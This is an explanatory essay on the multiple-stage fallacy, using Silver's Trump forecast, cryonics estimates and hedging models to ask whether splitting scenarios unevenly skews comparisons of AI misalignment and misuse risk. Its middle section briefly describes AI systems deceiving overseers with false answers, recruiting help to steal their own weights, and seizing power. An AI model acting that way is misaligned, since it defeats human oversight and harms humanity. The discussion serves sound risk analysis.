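# The Multiple-Stage Fallacy and Uneven Splitting in Comparisons of AI Misalignment and Misuse

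## What the multiple-stage fallacy is and why it matters for comparing AI risks

The multiple-stage fallacy is an alleged error in forecasting. A forecaster estimates the probability of an event by listing the stages that lead up to it, giving each stage a probability, and multiplying. The result is often very small, and critics hold that it is often too small, because the same procedure can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen. People regularly make this charge in disputes over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, though the standard example is an American primary election.

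### Silver's forecast and what became of it

In an August 2015 article titled "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", the statistician Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. In this kind of argument, a stage is one of a sequence of events that a scenario requires, each with its own probability. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists Silver's six stages: the "free-for-all" of the early campaign, "heightened scrutiny", the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the "winnowing" of weaker candidates, "delegate accumulation", and an "endgame" at the party convention.

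In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that a 50% chance of surviving each of the six stages gives Trump a 2% chance overall (1/64, or 1.6%, before rounding). He argued that the party would go to great lengths to stop Trump at the last stage, because parties want a reliable and electable nominee and Trump looked to him about as bad on both counts as a candidate could be.

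The same numbers also imply a forecast for every later point in the race.

| Stage | Chance of passing it | Chance, seen from August 2015, of getting past it | Chance of the nomination once past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 3.1% | 50% |
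| Endgame | 50% | 1.6% | 100% |

By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, so the August numbers put his chance at 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* compares that with the 74% chance implied by prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Trump's chance on the betting site PredictIt was a record 80% the day before the Super Tuesday primaries and 76% the day after, according to Gulf Times' *Cruz gains in online betting*. On Betfair, it was about 70% after he won Arizona and 56% roughly a week later, according to Silver in Political Wire. Silver thought the bettors were confused, since they also gave a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot. Still, even the lowest of these figures for Trump was more than double 25%, and he went on to win the nomination.

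The 25% follows from the August numbers, but Silver's later view was slightly different. In December, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he updated the article to warn that the hardest hurdles still lay ahead of Trump. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) recounts that by early January he had still moved to 12 or 13%. Iowa had not yet voted, so Trump had at most two stages behind him, and the original 50% per stage would have given 6.3%. To get 12.5% from four remaining stages, each needs a probability of about 59%, so Silver had raised his estimates for the later stages, but not by much.

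In May 2016, after the race was over, Silver published a long account of the mistake, which he did not attribute to bad luck. FiveThirtyEight's early odds were educated guesses rather than the output of a statistical model. Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes him as saying that he and his staff had been "basically acting like pundits", and like pundits they were slow to change their minds. They had no model because the present nomination system goes back only to 1972, and Silver thought the records were too patchy to support one.

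Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, a second report under that heading, lists Silver's five points about his failed forecast, none of which concerns multiplying stages. He blamed the lack of a model and a small historical sample, conceded a point to forecasters who rely on polls alone, and warned against concluding too much from one upset. Yudkowsky's diagnosis, the multiple-stage fallacy, made the forecast notorious in arguments about AI. Silver's explanation overlaps with it mainly where he admits that he updated too slowly.

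Silver also offered a corrected number, which he thought in hindsight should have been something like 10 to 12% based on the history. The Princeton forecaster Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, distrusted the new figure because it was high enough to spare embarrassment but low enough to stay credible, and he doubted that anyone would have seen it if Trump had lost. Two weeks earlier, in *Did data journalism lose*, Wang (2016) had attributed the slow retreat from the "six stages" to motivated reasoning by people who disliked Trump. One of Wang's readers identified where the number came from. Silver had compared Trump with six or eight earlier candidates, all of whom lost, and had assumed at the start that every possible success rate was equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, that assumption gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) probability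 of success, which is 12.5% for six candidates and 10% for eight.

The corrected figure is a direct estimate, a single probability for the whole scenario. The 2% is a product estimate, which comes from multiplying stage probabilities. For this one candidate, the forecaster's direct estimate was five or six times as large as his product estimate. The difference is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because he made the direct estimate after he knew the result.

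Trump's nomination doesn't by itself show whether Silver's method failed or an unlikely thing happened. Events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty, so judging a forecaster's 2% requires counting how many of a large number of such forecasts came true. Silver made this point in his own defence, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low number in August 2015 might have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. The nomination is still some evidence against the 2%, because it was six times as probable on a forecast of 12% as on a forecast of 2%. The comparison in March is a better test. By then only the last two stages remained, and bettors with the same news as Silver's readers put them far above even odds.

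### Why multiplying is valid

The conditional probability of a stage is its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. For three stages A, B and C, the chain rule of probability is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is true by definition. P(B given A) means P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C given A and B) means P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Substituting these into the right-hand side cancels everything except P(A and B and C). Silver's forecast works the same way with whole numbers. If 64 imaginary campaigns like Trump's start out and half of those remaining fail at each stage, the number left falls to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

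The rule holds for any number of stages, and they need not be independent. Yudkowsky noted that the market's 74% for the last two stages could break down into something like 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for then winning at the convention, which multiply to 72%. Splitting each of those stages in two would not change the product if the conditional probabilities were right, so a long list of stages is not in itself an error.

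If a product estimate comes out too low, either some of the probabilities or the list of stages must be wrong. The list is wrong if the outcome can happen without one of the stages, because the chain rule gives only the probability that *all* of them happen. Multiplying therefore suits conjunctive scenarios, which need every event on their list, rather than disjunctive ones, which need any one of them.

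### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and the dangers of AI, gave the fallacy its present name in the March 2016 post that criticised Silver. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, and the usual advice for avoiding it is to remember that every added detail makes a story less likely. Yudkowsky complained that people had learned to misuse this advice by breaking any event they doubted into apparent stages, then invoking the conjunction fallacy to make the event look improbable.

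He named three components of the fallacy. First, forecasters judge a later stage without fully imagining a world in which every earlier stage has already happened, so they condition too weakly. Second, they leave out routes to the outcome that don't require every stage on the list. Third, they favour probabilities near the middle of the scale, so each added stage lowers the product regardless of the facts.

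He added, about the last of these, that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. A long list is therefore a reason for suspicion, since the person who doubts the conclusion often decides how many stages to list.

It is debatable whether Silver's forecast shows all three faults. Yudkowsky did not think an omitted route mattered much in this case. Arbital does count an omitted route, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention. But removing the "endgame" stage would only have raised the forecast from 1.6% to 3.1%, so if the August forecast was badly wrong, most of the error came from the 50% estimates for the other stages.

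Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the name invites people to reject an estimate just because it has several stages, without showing that any particular number is wrong. Yudkowsky's other example was an article in which the blogger Jeff Kaufman multiplied probabilities to get a low chance of revival after cryonic freezing. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), shared the readers' objection. He replied that he had made every number conditional on the earlier ones, that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that two examples are too few to settle whether the method generally helps or hurts. He agreed that people can mislead themselves with it.

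The objectors are right that the name "fallacy" is misleading, since the chain rule makes it valid to multiply conditional probabilities across stages. The charge is defensible only against someone who reaches a low probability by misjudging the stage probabilities or by leaving out other routes to the outcome. Whoever makes the charge still has to show that the estimate contains one of these errors.

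### Two kinds of AI catastrophe

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, separates the two by whether the system or its user has the bad intent. Its examples are modest in scale, such as a model giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be false, or a hacker getting a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The paper counts harmful use as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes. The wider definition at the start of this paragraph is more useful for catastrophes, because a developer might misuse the system.

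*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a catastrophic scenario for each danger. It assumes an AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people and could dominate humanity if it tried. In the misalignment scenario, the AI's aims differ from the ones its designers meant to give it. Power and resources help with almost any aim, so the AI acquires them, and humanity loses control of its future. In the misuse scenario, the AI does what its operators want, and the few people who control it use it to take over, either in secret or by manipulating the public into accepting them as leaders.

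Misalignment and misuse can occur together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. An analyst who compares the two risks has to decide whether to count such a case as misalignment, misuse, or both.

The analyst chooses how many stages each scenario has. Splitting a scenario into stages or routes, so that each can have its own estimate, is called decomposition, and the number of stages is the granularity. An analyst could give the misuse scenario a single probability, or split it into stages based on the defences that Shah and colleagues describe against misuse by outsiders. Someone with bad intentions has to get access to the system, overcome its training to refuse harmful requests, escape monitoring, and then defeat whatever protections the rest of society has. The takeover scenario can also be split into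 more or fewer stages. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of it multiplies six probabilities.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, because a system that reliably does what its operators want will also do so for operators with terrible aims. If they are right, developers and governments sometimes have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other, and the right choice depends partly on the relative size of the two risks. A method that produces too low an estimate of misalignment risk would bias that choice toward reducing misuse.

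Suppose an analyst splits misaligned takeover into six stages and catastrophic misuse into one or two, and takeover comes out much less likely. The uneven split would make no difference if the analyst judged every conditional probability correctly and left out no route. But if the analyst assigned 50% to every stage, as Silver did, the number of stages alone would put takeover at 1.6% and misuse at 50% or 25%. Real analysts fall somewhere between these two cases, so the question is whether the split itself lowers their estimate of misaligned takeover, and if so, by how much.

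## Failing to update on the earlier stages

The first fault Yudkowsky named is conditioning too weakly on the earlier stages. Some people use the ordinary probability of a later stage, as though the earlier ones carried no information about it. Others try to account for the earlier stages but don't adjust enough, because people respond less to an imagined surprise than to a real one. He suspected that Silver had forecast the spring delegate count by picturing Trump as he was in August, rather than a Trump who had kept winning until March.

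### An example with two kinds of world

Suppose a scenario has four stages, and the forecaster doesn't know whether the world is favourable or unfavourable to the scenario. Each stage passes with probability 0.9 in a favourable world and 0.1 in an unfavourable one. The two kinds of world are equally likely, and the stages are independent within each kind.

Taken by itself, every stage has a 50% chance, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Four of these multiply to about 6%. The correct figure comes from working out each kind of world separately and averaging:

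½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = 32.8%

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates at each stage. Passing the first stage is nine times as probable in a favourable world as in an unfavourable one, so it raises the chance that the world is favourable from 50% to 90%. The probability of passing the second stage is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

| Stage | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier passes | Chance of passing this stage, given the earlier passes | Correct product so far | Product with 50% at every stage |
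|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 32.8% | 6.3% |

The error grows with the number of stages. With two stages, multiplying without updating gives 25% instead of 41%, which is too low by a factor of 1.6. With six, it gives 1.6% instead of 27%, which is too low by a factor of 17. An analyst who never updates, and who splits one scenario into six stages and another into two, will underestimate the probability of the first far more than that of the second, even if the two are equally likely.

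The size of the error depends on how different the two kinds of world are. If each stage passes with probability 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other, multiplying without updating gives 32% for four stages when the correct figure is 39%, a small difference by the standards of this subject. Partial updating also reduces the error. In the original example, a forecaster who moves halfway from 50% to the correct figure at each later stage gets about 16%, roughly half the true value.

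### Supposing something and learning it

In principle, supposing that something happened should change a person's other probabilities exactly as much as learning that it did. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether this was true of Princeton undergraduates, using Bill Clinton's results in swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group saw on a website that Clinton had won (or lost) a state and then estimated the chance that he had won (or lost) another. A second group only supposed the first result and made the same estimate, and a third estimated the chance for the second state with no mention of a first.

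The students who had learned a result gave an average of 64%. Those who had supposed it gave 53%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 51% given by students who had heard nothing. The two states had gone the same way in 60% of the pairs, so the students who had learned a result overshot by about four points, and those who had supposed it fell about seven points short.

Each group had only 20 students, and two further experiments with decks of cards left the direction of the error less clear. Supposing made the answers less accurate in both, as before, but in one it also made them more extreme. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the problem may be a failure of imagination, and asked whether readers could predict what else they would believe if lions turned up in their neighbourhood.

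In *Contingent Belief Updating* (2024), Aina, Amelio and Brütt ran an experiment closer to the example with two kinds of world. Participants knew the mixture of blue and orange balls in each of two bags. A computer chose a bag at even odds and drew a ball from it, and the participants judged which bag it had come from. Some saw the colour first. Others had to answer for a colour that the computer might have drawn, and their answers were on average more than 50% further from the correct one. They also underreacted to the ball more often. Having to imagine the colour did more harm when the colour was strong evidence, so people may do especially badly when they imagine a surprising stage, because surprises are often the strongest evidence.

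A third group answered for both possible colours side by side. This removed the harm when blue was as common in one bag as orange was in the other, but had no effect otherwise. Forecasters might therefore do better if they also imagined the stage failing, though few real forecasts are this symmetrical.

Both studies support Yudkowsky's claim about the direction of the error, at least where one event makes another more likely. They provide little evidence about its size in a six-stage forecast. The participants imagined one event at a time, and in the bag experiment they knew what the bags contained, whereas a forecaster has to work out what the possible worlds are.

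### Correlation as the main fault

Aron T argued in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that forecasters almost always underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated. He considered this the main fault in product estimates and thought critics made too much of omitted routes. He was 75% confident that his claims were largely correct, and he had seen no good evidence for the common claim that product estimates have been too low in practice.

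One of his reasons is that a forecaster's answers to different questions often come from the same few general beliefs. Someone who thinks that technology changes smoothly might therefore doubt both that aligning AI will be hard and that a misaligned AI could take over. If alignment turned out to be hard, this person should trust the general belief less, and so should also be less doubtful about takeover. But when imagining that alignment is hard, a forecaster can easily leave the general belief unchanged.

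His other reason is that people usually estimate the probability of something like an AI takeover because somebody else thinks it is high, so each stage that happens is evidence for that person's whole outlook, including parts the doubter doesn't understand. Aron T compared this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each bet were different and it is still unclear what was wrong with the earlier bets.

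The strength of this second argument depends on which stages the two sides disagree about. Passing a stage favours the rival view only to the extent that the rival thought passing more likely than the doubter did. If the rival gives each stage a probability of 0.9 and the doubter gives it 0.1, three passes favour the rival by 729 to 1. If the doubter gives each stage 0.6 instead, three passes favour the rival by only 3.4 to 1. If the two sides agree about the first three stages and disagree only about the fourth, passing the first three gives the doubter no reason to defer to the rival on the fourth. The argument is strongest when the doubter is more sceptical than the rival at every stage.

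Aron T looked for evidence in the probabilities given by reviewers of Carlsmith's six-stage estimate. He converted these to log-odds and calculated how the answers for each pair of stages correlated across the reviewers. Six stages make 15 pairs, and 13 of the correlations were positive. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin give 13 or more heads only about 0.4% of the time, but he told readers to put almost no trust in that comparison. The 15 correlations aren't independent, and he wondered whether he would have included them if they had gone against him. He had also left out one reviewer and divided another's combined figures equally among several stages, which may have made that reviewer's answers more alike.

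A more basic problem is that the table measures correlation between people's answers, not between events. A reviewer who is sure that the world is favourable will answer 0.9 at every stage, and one who is sure of the opposite will answer 0.1. Their answers correlate perfectly, yet neither has failed to update on anything. The table is weak evidence that some general outlook divides the reviewers. If so, anyone unsure which outlook is right should treat the stages as linked. The order in which an analyst combines the answers also matters. Averaging these two reviewers' answers at each of four stages and then multiplying gives 6%, but multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging gives 33%.

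### A result from logical induction

Aron T also offered a mathematical argument, which uses the theory in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them over time. The theory treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trading strategy that a computer can work out efficiently (in polynomial time) to make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

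The result combines two of their theorems. According to one, if an efficient program lists provable statements, the inductor's probability for the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them. According to the other theorem, if an inductor conditions on a growing list of such statements, its conditional probabilities also form a logical inductor, for a theory that includes those statements as axioms.

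Now let an efficient program produce statements ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, all consistent with the original theory. In the enlarged theory every one of them is an axiom, so every one is trivially provable, and the first theorem applies. Hence:

Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ given ψ₁ and ψ₂ and ... and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

This holds even if each statement looked improbable at first. The inductor doesn't need an explanation of why the program keeps being right, which is why Aron T took the result as a formal version of deferring to a rival whose reasoning one can't follow. The example with two kinds of world has a similar pattern, except that its conditional probability levels off at 90%.

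The result is very weak support for a claim about real forecasts, though. It describes what happens after an unlimited number of statements, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", with poor bounds on how fast it converges. They also prove that replacing an inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones still leaves a logical inductor, so the theorem does not constrain a forecast with six stages. The theorem makes it plausible that a good reasoner learns from a long run of successes, but it does not show whether three are enough.

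### The dispute over cryonics

Labelling a list of probabilities "conditional on the above" is easier than establishing that they are conditional. Yudkowsky and Kaufman disagreed about whether the probabilities in Kaufman's cryonics estimate were. Kaufman's *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) lists about thirty things that could go wrong with the freezing, storage or revival. Yudkowsky called the list an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy, and said that it both failed to condition properly and ignored alternative routes.

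Kaufman replied that his numbers were already conditional, and pointed to a footnote that he thought Yudkowsky might have missed. For instance, his probability that his cryonics company would go out of business applied only if society hadn't already collapsed. He also saw one main route to revival, in which people in the future scan the frozen brain and run it as a computer simulation. He gave reviving the body itself less than a 0.1% chance, because the chemicals that protect the tissue during freezing are toxic.

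The footnote answers the charge that Kaufman used unconditional probabilities, but it doesn't show that he updated far enough on the earlier stages. He agreed that updating far enough is really hard, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He could point to one estimate where he had tried. He thought it fairly unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

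A reader of Yudkowsky's post made the objection more concrete. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would both go well. If they did, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful. In that case somebody would be more likely to develop revival technology, and the reader thought that nine of the ten probabilities of failure at that point should fall. Kaufman had adjusted for cheap computers, but the reader doubted that he had allowed for all such possibilities across about thirty items.

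But even with the revival stages fully corrected, the chance of revival can't be higher than the chance of getting through freezing and storage. If the 3% for those earlier stages is right, the chance of revival is at most 3%, or 1 in 33, which is the point at which Kaufman would have signed up. To get a much higher figure, Yudkowsky would have had to show that the numbers for freezing and storage were also too pessimistic.

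Kaufman later put a similar list to several friends, and the answers suggest that the format was not the main source of his pessimism. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* reports the answers to 24 questions, each of which assumed that all the previous steps had succeeded. One friend's answers implied odds of success of 1 to 2, another's 1 to 44, and Kaufman's own 1 to 1,500. They disagreed most about whether current methods of freezing preserve everything that matters in the brain. Kaufman put the chance of failure there at 95%, largely because of a neuroscientist's comments, while the others' answers ranged from 0 to 60%. That answer alone divides his estimate by 20, and if it was wrong, the mistake was about neuroscience rather than a result of the format.

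*generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* is an online dialogue about whether an argument for AI catastrophe commits the fallacy. In a reply, one commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had identified something real, but complained that too many readers had picked up the name without learning which mistakes it stands for, a complaint that also fits this dispute.

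Forecasters can also be careless by treating the word "conditional" as a defence. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the alignment researcher Max Harms criticised a pseudonymous blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The blogger had said that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages, but Harms answered that saying so doesn't mean a forecaster has avoided the fallacy. A more useful defence is to describe the world after the earlier stages and show which later numbers changed because of it, as Kaufman did with the cost of computing.

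### When one stage makes the next less likely

An earlier stage can also make a later one less likely. Suppose a thief needs both a copied key and an unguarded door, and each has a 50% chance. Copying the key sometimes arouses suspicion, so the door is unguarded only 20% of the time after someone has copied the key, and 80% of the time otherwise. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives a 25% chance of theft, but the correct figure is 50% × 20%, or 10%, so a forecaster who ignores the connection overestimates the chance of theft.

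One of the stages that Harms criticised has this structure. Bentham's Bulldog expected a misaligned AI to have "near misses", failed attempts at serious harm before it was capable enough to succeed. He gave a 60% chance that people would respond by shutting it down, which leaves 40% for the scenario to continue. Someone who asked only how likely governments are to shut down advanced AI in general might say 10%, and would then enter 90% at this stage instead of 40%, more than doubling the final estimate. Silver made a similar argument about an election when he expected the Republican party to go to great lengths to stop Trump.

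The same warning can also be evidence in the other direction. According to the reply to the dialogue, if a company deals with three problems in a row after they occur, it becomes less likely that the company will prevent the fourth. A near miss alerts the defenders, but if they do little about it, that is evidence that they will do little about the next one. A forecaster therefore has to work out exactly what happened at the earlier stage before deciding whether it raises or lowers the probability of the later one.

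Where passing one stage makes passing the next more likely, failing to update lowers the estimated probability of the outcome the stages lead to. That outcome may be survival, in which case the error makes catastrophe look more likely. Harms imagines a forecaster who splits humanity's survival of superintelligent AI into a hundred years and assigns each a 99% chance of survival, which gives a 37% chance of surviving them all and a 63% chance of extinction. But by 2093, people would have lived alongside such systems for decades, which would be strong evidence that their world was one of the safer ones. The 99% for that year doesn't reflect this evidence.

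## Hedged stage probabilities and the number of stages

A forecaster who updates correctly on the earlier stages can still get a product that is too low by avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1. Yudkowsky thought that people who had read a lot about overconfidence were especially prone to this. He asked readers to imagine how overconfident his estimates of 90% and 80% for Trump's last two stages would have sounded without a prediction market to support them.

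Hedging here means giving a number closer to 50% than the evidence supports. An answer of 60% isn't a hedge if the evidence supports only 60%, so nobody can tell from a single number whether the forecaster hedged.

### Whether forecasters hedge

Mandel and Tetlock (2018) write in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence agencies warn their analysts about overconfidence and say almost nothing about underconfidence. They suspect that these one-sided warnings mostly lead analysts to move all their answers towards the middle without thinking any harder. Analysts do seem to hedge a little. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports against what happened. The probabilities matched the outcomes very well, and most of the remaining error was underconfidence. An account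 of the study in Policy Options adds that the analysts were more underconfident on hard forecasts than on easy ones.

Making the analysts' forecasts more extreme after the fact brought them closer to the outcomes. Mandel and Tetlock report the same for a geopolitical forecasting tournament, but this is weaker evidence of hedging because some of the work behind it concerns averages of many people's forecasts. An average can be too moderate even if no individual hedges, since each person may lack evidence that the others have.

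Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that underconfidence was the problem. One saw no particular evidence that people often make this mistake, and worried much more about overconfidence in oversimplified models. But the two errors can occur together, because underconfident probabilities at every stage can multiply to an overconfident 2% for the whole event.

People also make large errors that have nothing to do with hedging. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that trial leaders gave their trials, on average, a 59.6% chance of a statistically significant main result, a 78.8% chance of recruiting enough patients and a 72.2% chance of closing on time. The actual rates were 43.3%, 42.7% and 13.4%. The leaders presumably wanted every stage to succeed. If a project needed all three outcomes and they were independent,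 the predictions would multiply to 34%, far above the 2.5% given by the actual rates.

### What hedging does to a product

Suppose an event has a true probability of 50% and a forecaster splits it into *n* equally likely stages. To reach 50% overall, the forecaster must give each stage a probability of 0.5^(1/*n*), which gets closer to 1 as the number of stages increases. It is 0.71 for two stages and 0.97 for twenty.

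Log-odds are a convenient scale for modelling a reluctance to do that. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, 99% has 4.6, and 10% has −2.2. The scale has no ends, so shrinking the log-odds by a constant factor moves every probability towards 50% without ever crossing it:

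judged log-odds = λ × true log-odds

"True" means the probability that the evidence supports. A forecaster with λ = 1 doesn't hedge, and one with λ = 0 assigns 50% to every stage, as Silver did for Trump's six. With λ = 0.7, 90% becomes 82% and 99% becomes 96%.

This is a simple case of the linear-in-log-odds model, a standard model of how people distort probabilities. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) lists it among the classical models. The general model also has a constant, so the probability people leave unchanged need not be 50%. The value 0.7 is only an illustration.

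| Number of stages | True probability of each | Judged probability of each (λ = 0.7) | Product of the judged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 16% |

This forecaster gives the right answer when asked about the whole event. When the event is split into twenty stages, the forecaster's estimate for each stage is only about five percentage points too low, but the product of the estimates is a third of the right answer. With a hundred stages, the product would fall below 5%.

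When *n* is large, the true chance of failing at each stage is about 0.69/*n*, and hedging turns this into about (0.69/*n*)^0.7. Over *n* stages, the hedged chances of failure add up to 0.77 × *n*^0.3, which grows without limit, so the product of the stage probabilities goes to zero. Yudkowsky's claim that enough stages can drive any probability to zero is therefore correct for a forecaster who hedges this way. The online dialogue on AI catastrophe makes the same point with 24 stages.

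Kaufman's cryonics estimate listed about thirty things that could go wrong, so there were many probabilities that could be hedged. One reader of Yudkowsky's post found the analysis plausible on the whole, but thought Kaufman had given too much probability to "other" failures, the catch-all items for anything he hadn't listed. Kaufman replied that he had since built a new model, in which he removed most of that probability and dropped the steps he thought very likely to succeed.

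Dropping near-certain stages is a sensible precaution for anyone who hedges their probabilities. If a stage's true probability is 0.98, dropping it makes the product 2% too high, while keeping it at a hedged 0.94 makes the product 4% too low.

### When hedging makes the product too high

Hedging raises any stage probability that is truly below one half. If an event has six stages of 0.1 each, its true probability is one in a million. With λ = 0.7, the forecaster judges each stage at about 0.18, and the product is about 31 in a million, some thirty times too high.

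So hedging makes the product too low if every stage is truly more likely than not, and too high if every stage is truly less likely than not. With *n* equal stages, the threshold is a true probability of 1/2^*n* for the whole event, which is 25% for two stages and 1.6% for six. A forecaster who hedges on six equal stages will underestimate an event whose true probability is 10% and overestimate one whose true probability is 0.1%.

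When some stages are likely and others unlikely, hedging makes the overall probability too low if the ratios of judged to true stage probabilities multiply to less than 1, and too high if they multiply to more than 1. Unlikely stages have more effect on this product. With λ = 0.7, hedging multiplies a stage probability of 0.1 by 1.77 but one of 0.9 by only 0.91, so it takes seven stages at 0.9 to cancel one at 0.1. A long list with one very unlikely stage may therefore give too high an overall probability, even if the forecaster has hedged every stage.

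This limits Yudkowsky's charge. A critic who says hedging has made a product estimate too low assumes that most of the stages are actually likely, which may be what the two sides disagree about.

In this model, though, splitting an event gives a lower estimate than asking the same forecaster about it directly, whatever the true probability. A direct estimate of the one-in-a-million event would be 63 in a million. The six-stage product is half as large, which makes it more accurate in this case.

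The proof is short. Multiplying log-odds by λ is the same as raising the odds to the power λ. Let *a* be the odds against passing one stage and *b* the odds against passing the next. The odds against passing both are (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) − 1, which equals *a* + *b* + *ab*. A forecaster who hedges on the combined event gives odds against it of

(*a* + *b* + *ab*)^λ

Hedging on each stage and then multiplying gives odds against it of

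*a*^λ + *b*^λ + (*ab*)^λ

When λ is between 0 and 1, raising a sum to the power λ gives less than raising each part to that power and adding the results. For example, the square root of 9 + 16 is 5, but the square roots of 9 and 16 add up to 7. Multiplying therefore always gives longer odds against the event, and the same argument applies each time the forecaster splits a stage again.

The proof assumes that people hedge equally on stages and on whole scenarios. If they hedge less on a concrete question about one stage than on a vague question about a whole scenario, splitting could still make their estimates more accurate.

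### The effect on a comparison

Suppose an analyst understates every stage probability by the same fraction δ, so that a true 0.8 becomes 0.72 when δ is 10%. A scenario with *n* stages and true probability *P* then gets an estimate of *P*(1 − δ)^*n*. A scenario with *m* stages and true probability *Q* gets *Q*(1 − δ)^*m*. Dividing one by the other gives

estimated ratio = (*P*/*Q*) × (1 − δ)^(*n* − *m*)

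For a given δ, the factor depends only on the difference in the number of stages. For six stages against two, it is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 if δ is 10%, and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if δ is 20%. If the two scenarios were equally likely, the one with six stages would seem about a third less likely than the other at a δ of 10%, and less than half as likely at 20%.

The formula fails for stages near certainty, because no true probability can exceed 1. An analyst who gives a stage 0.95 can't have understated it by more than 5%, and one who understates every stage by 20% never gives a number above 0.8. Dividing each probability in a published list by 0.8 can therefore produce impossible values, so the results need to be checked.

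A constant δ also doesn't match the log-odds model very well. With λ = 0.7, the understatement is zero for a stage with probability 0.5, rises to about 9% for stages a little above 0.8, and falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. The forecaster would have to hedge much more heavily to understate a stage by 20%, for instance by answering 0.68 when the evidence supports 0.85.

But the constant fraction can also understate the distortion, because it leaves out the stages whose probabilities hedging raises. Suppose two scenarios each have a true probability of 10%, and an analyst with λ = 0.7 splits one into six equal stages and the other into two. Hedging lowers the six stage probabilities from their true value of 0.68, giving a product of 6.2%, but raises the other two from 0.32, giving 13.6%. The analyst would conclude that the second scenario was more than twice as likely as the first,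 although they are equally likely and λ was the same for both.

### Experiments on equal shares

Psychologists have studied a related tendency called partition dependence, in which people's probabilities move closer to equal shares for whatever categories the question presents. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced it just by rewording questions. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and so a probability of one half, while asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a probability of one seventh. University of Chicago undergraduates gave median answers of 30% to the first wording and 15% to the second, according to a review chapter by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb in Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005).

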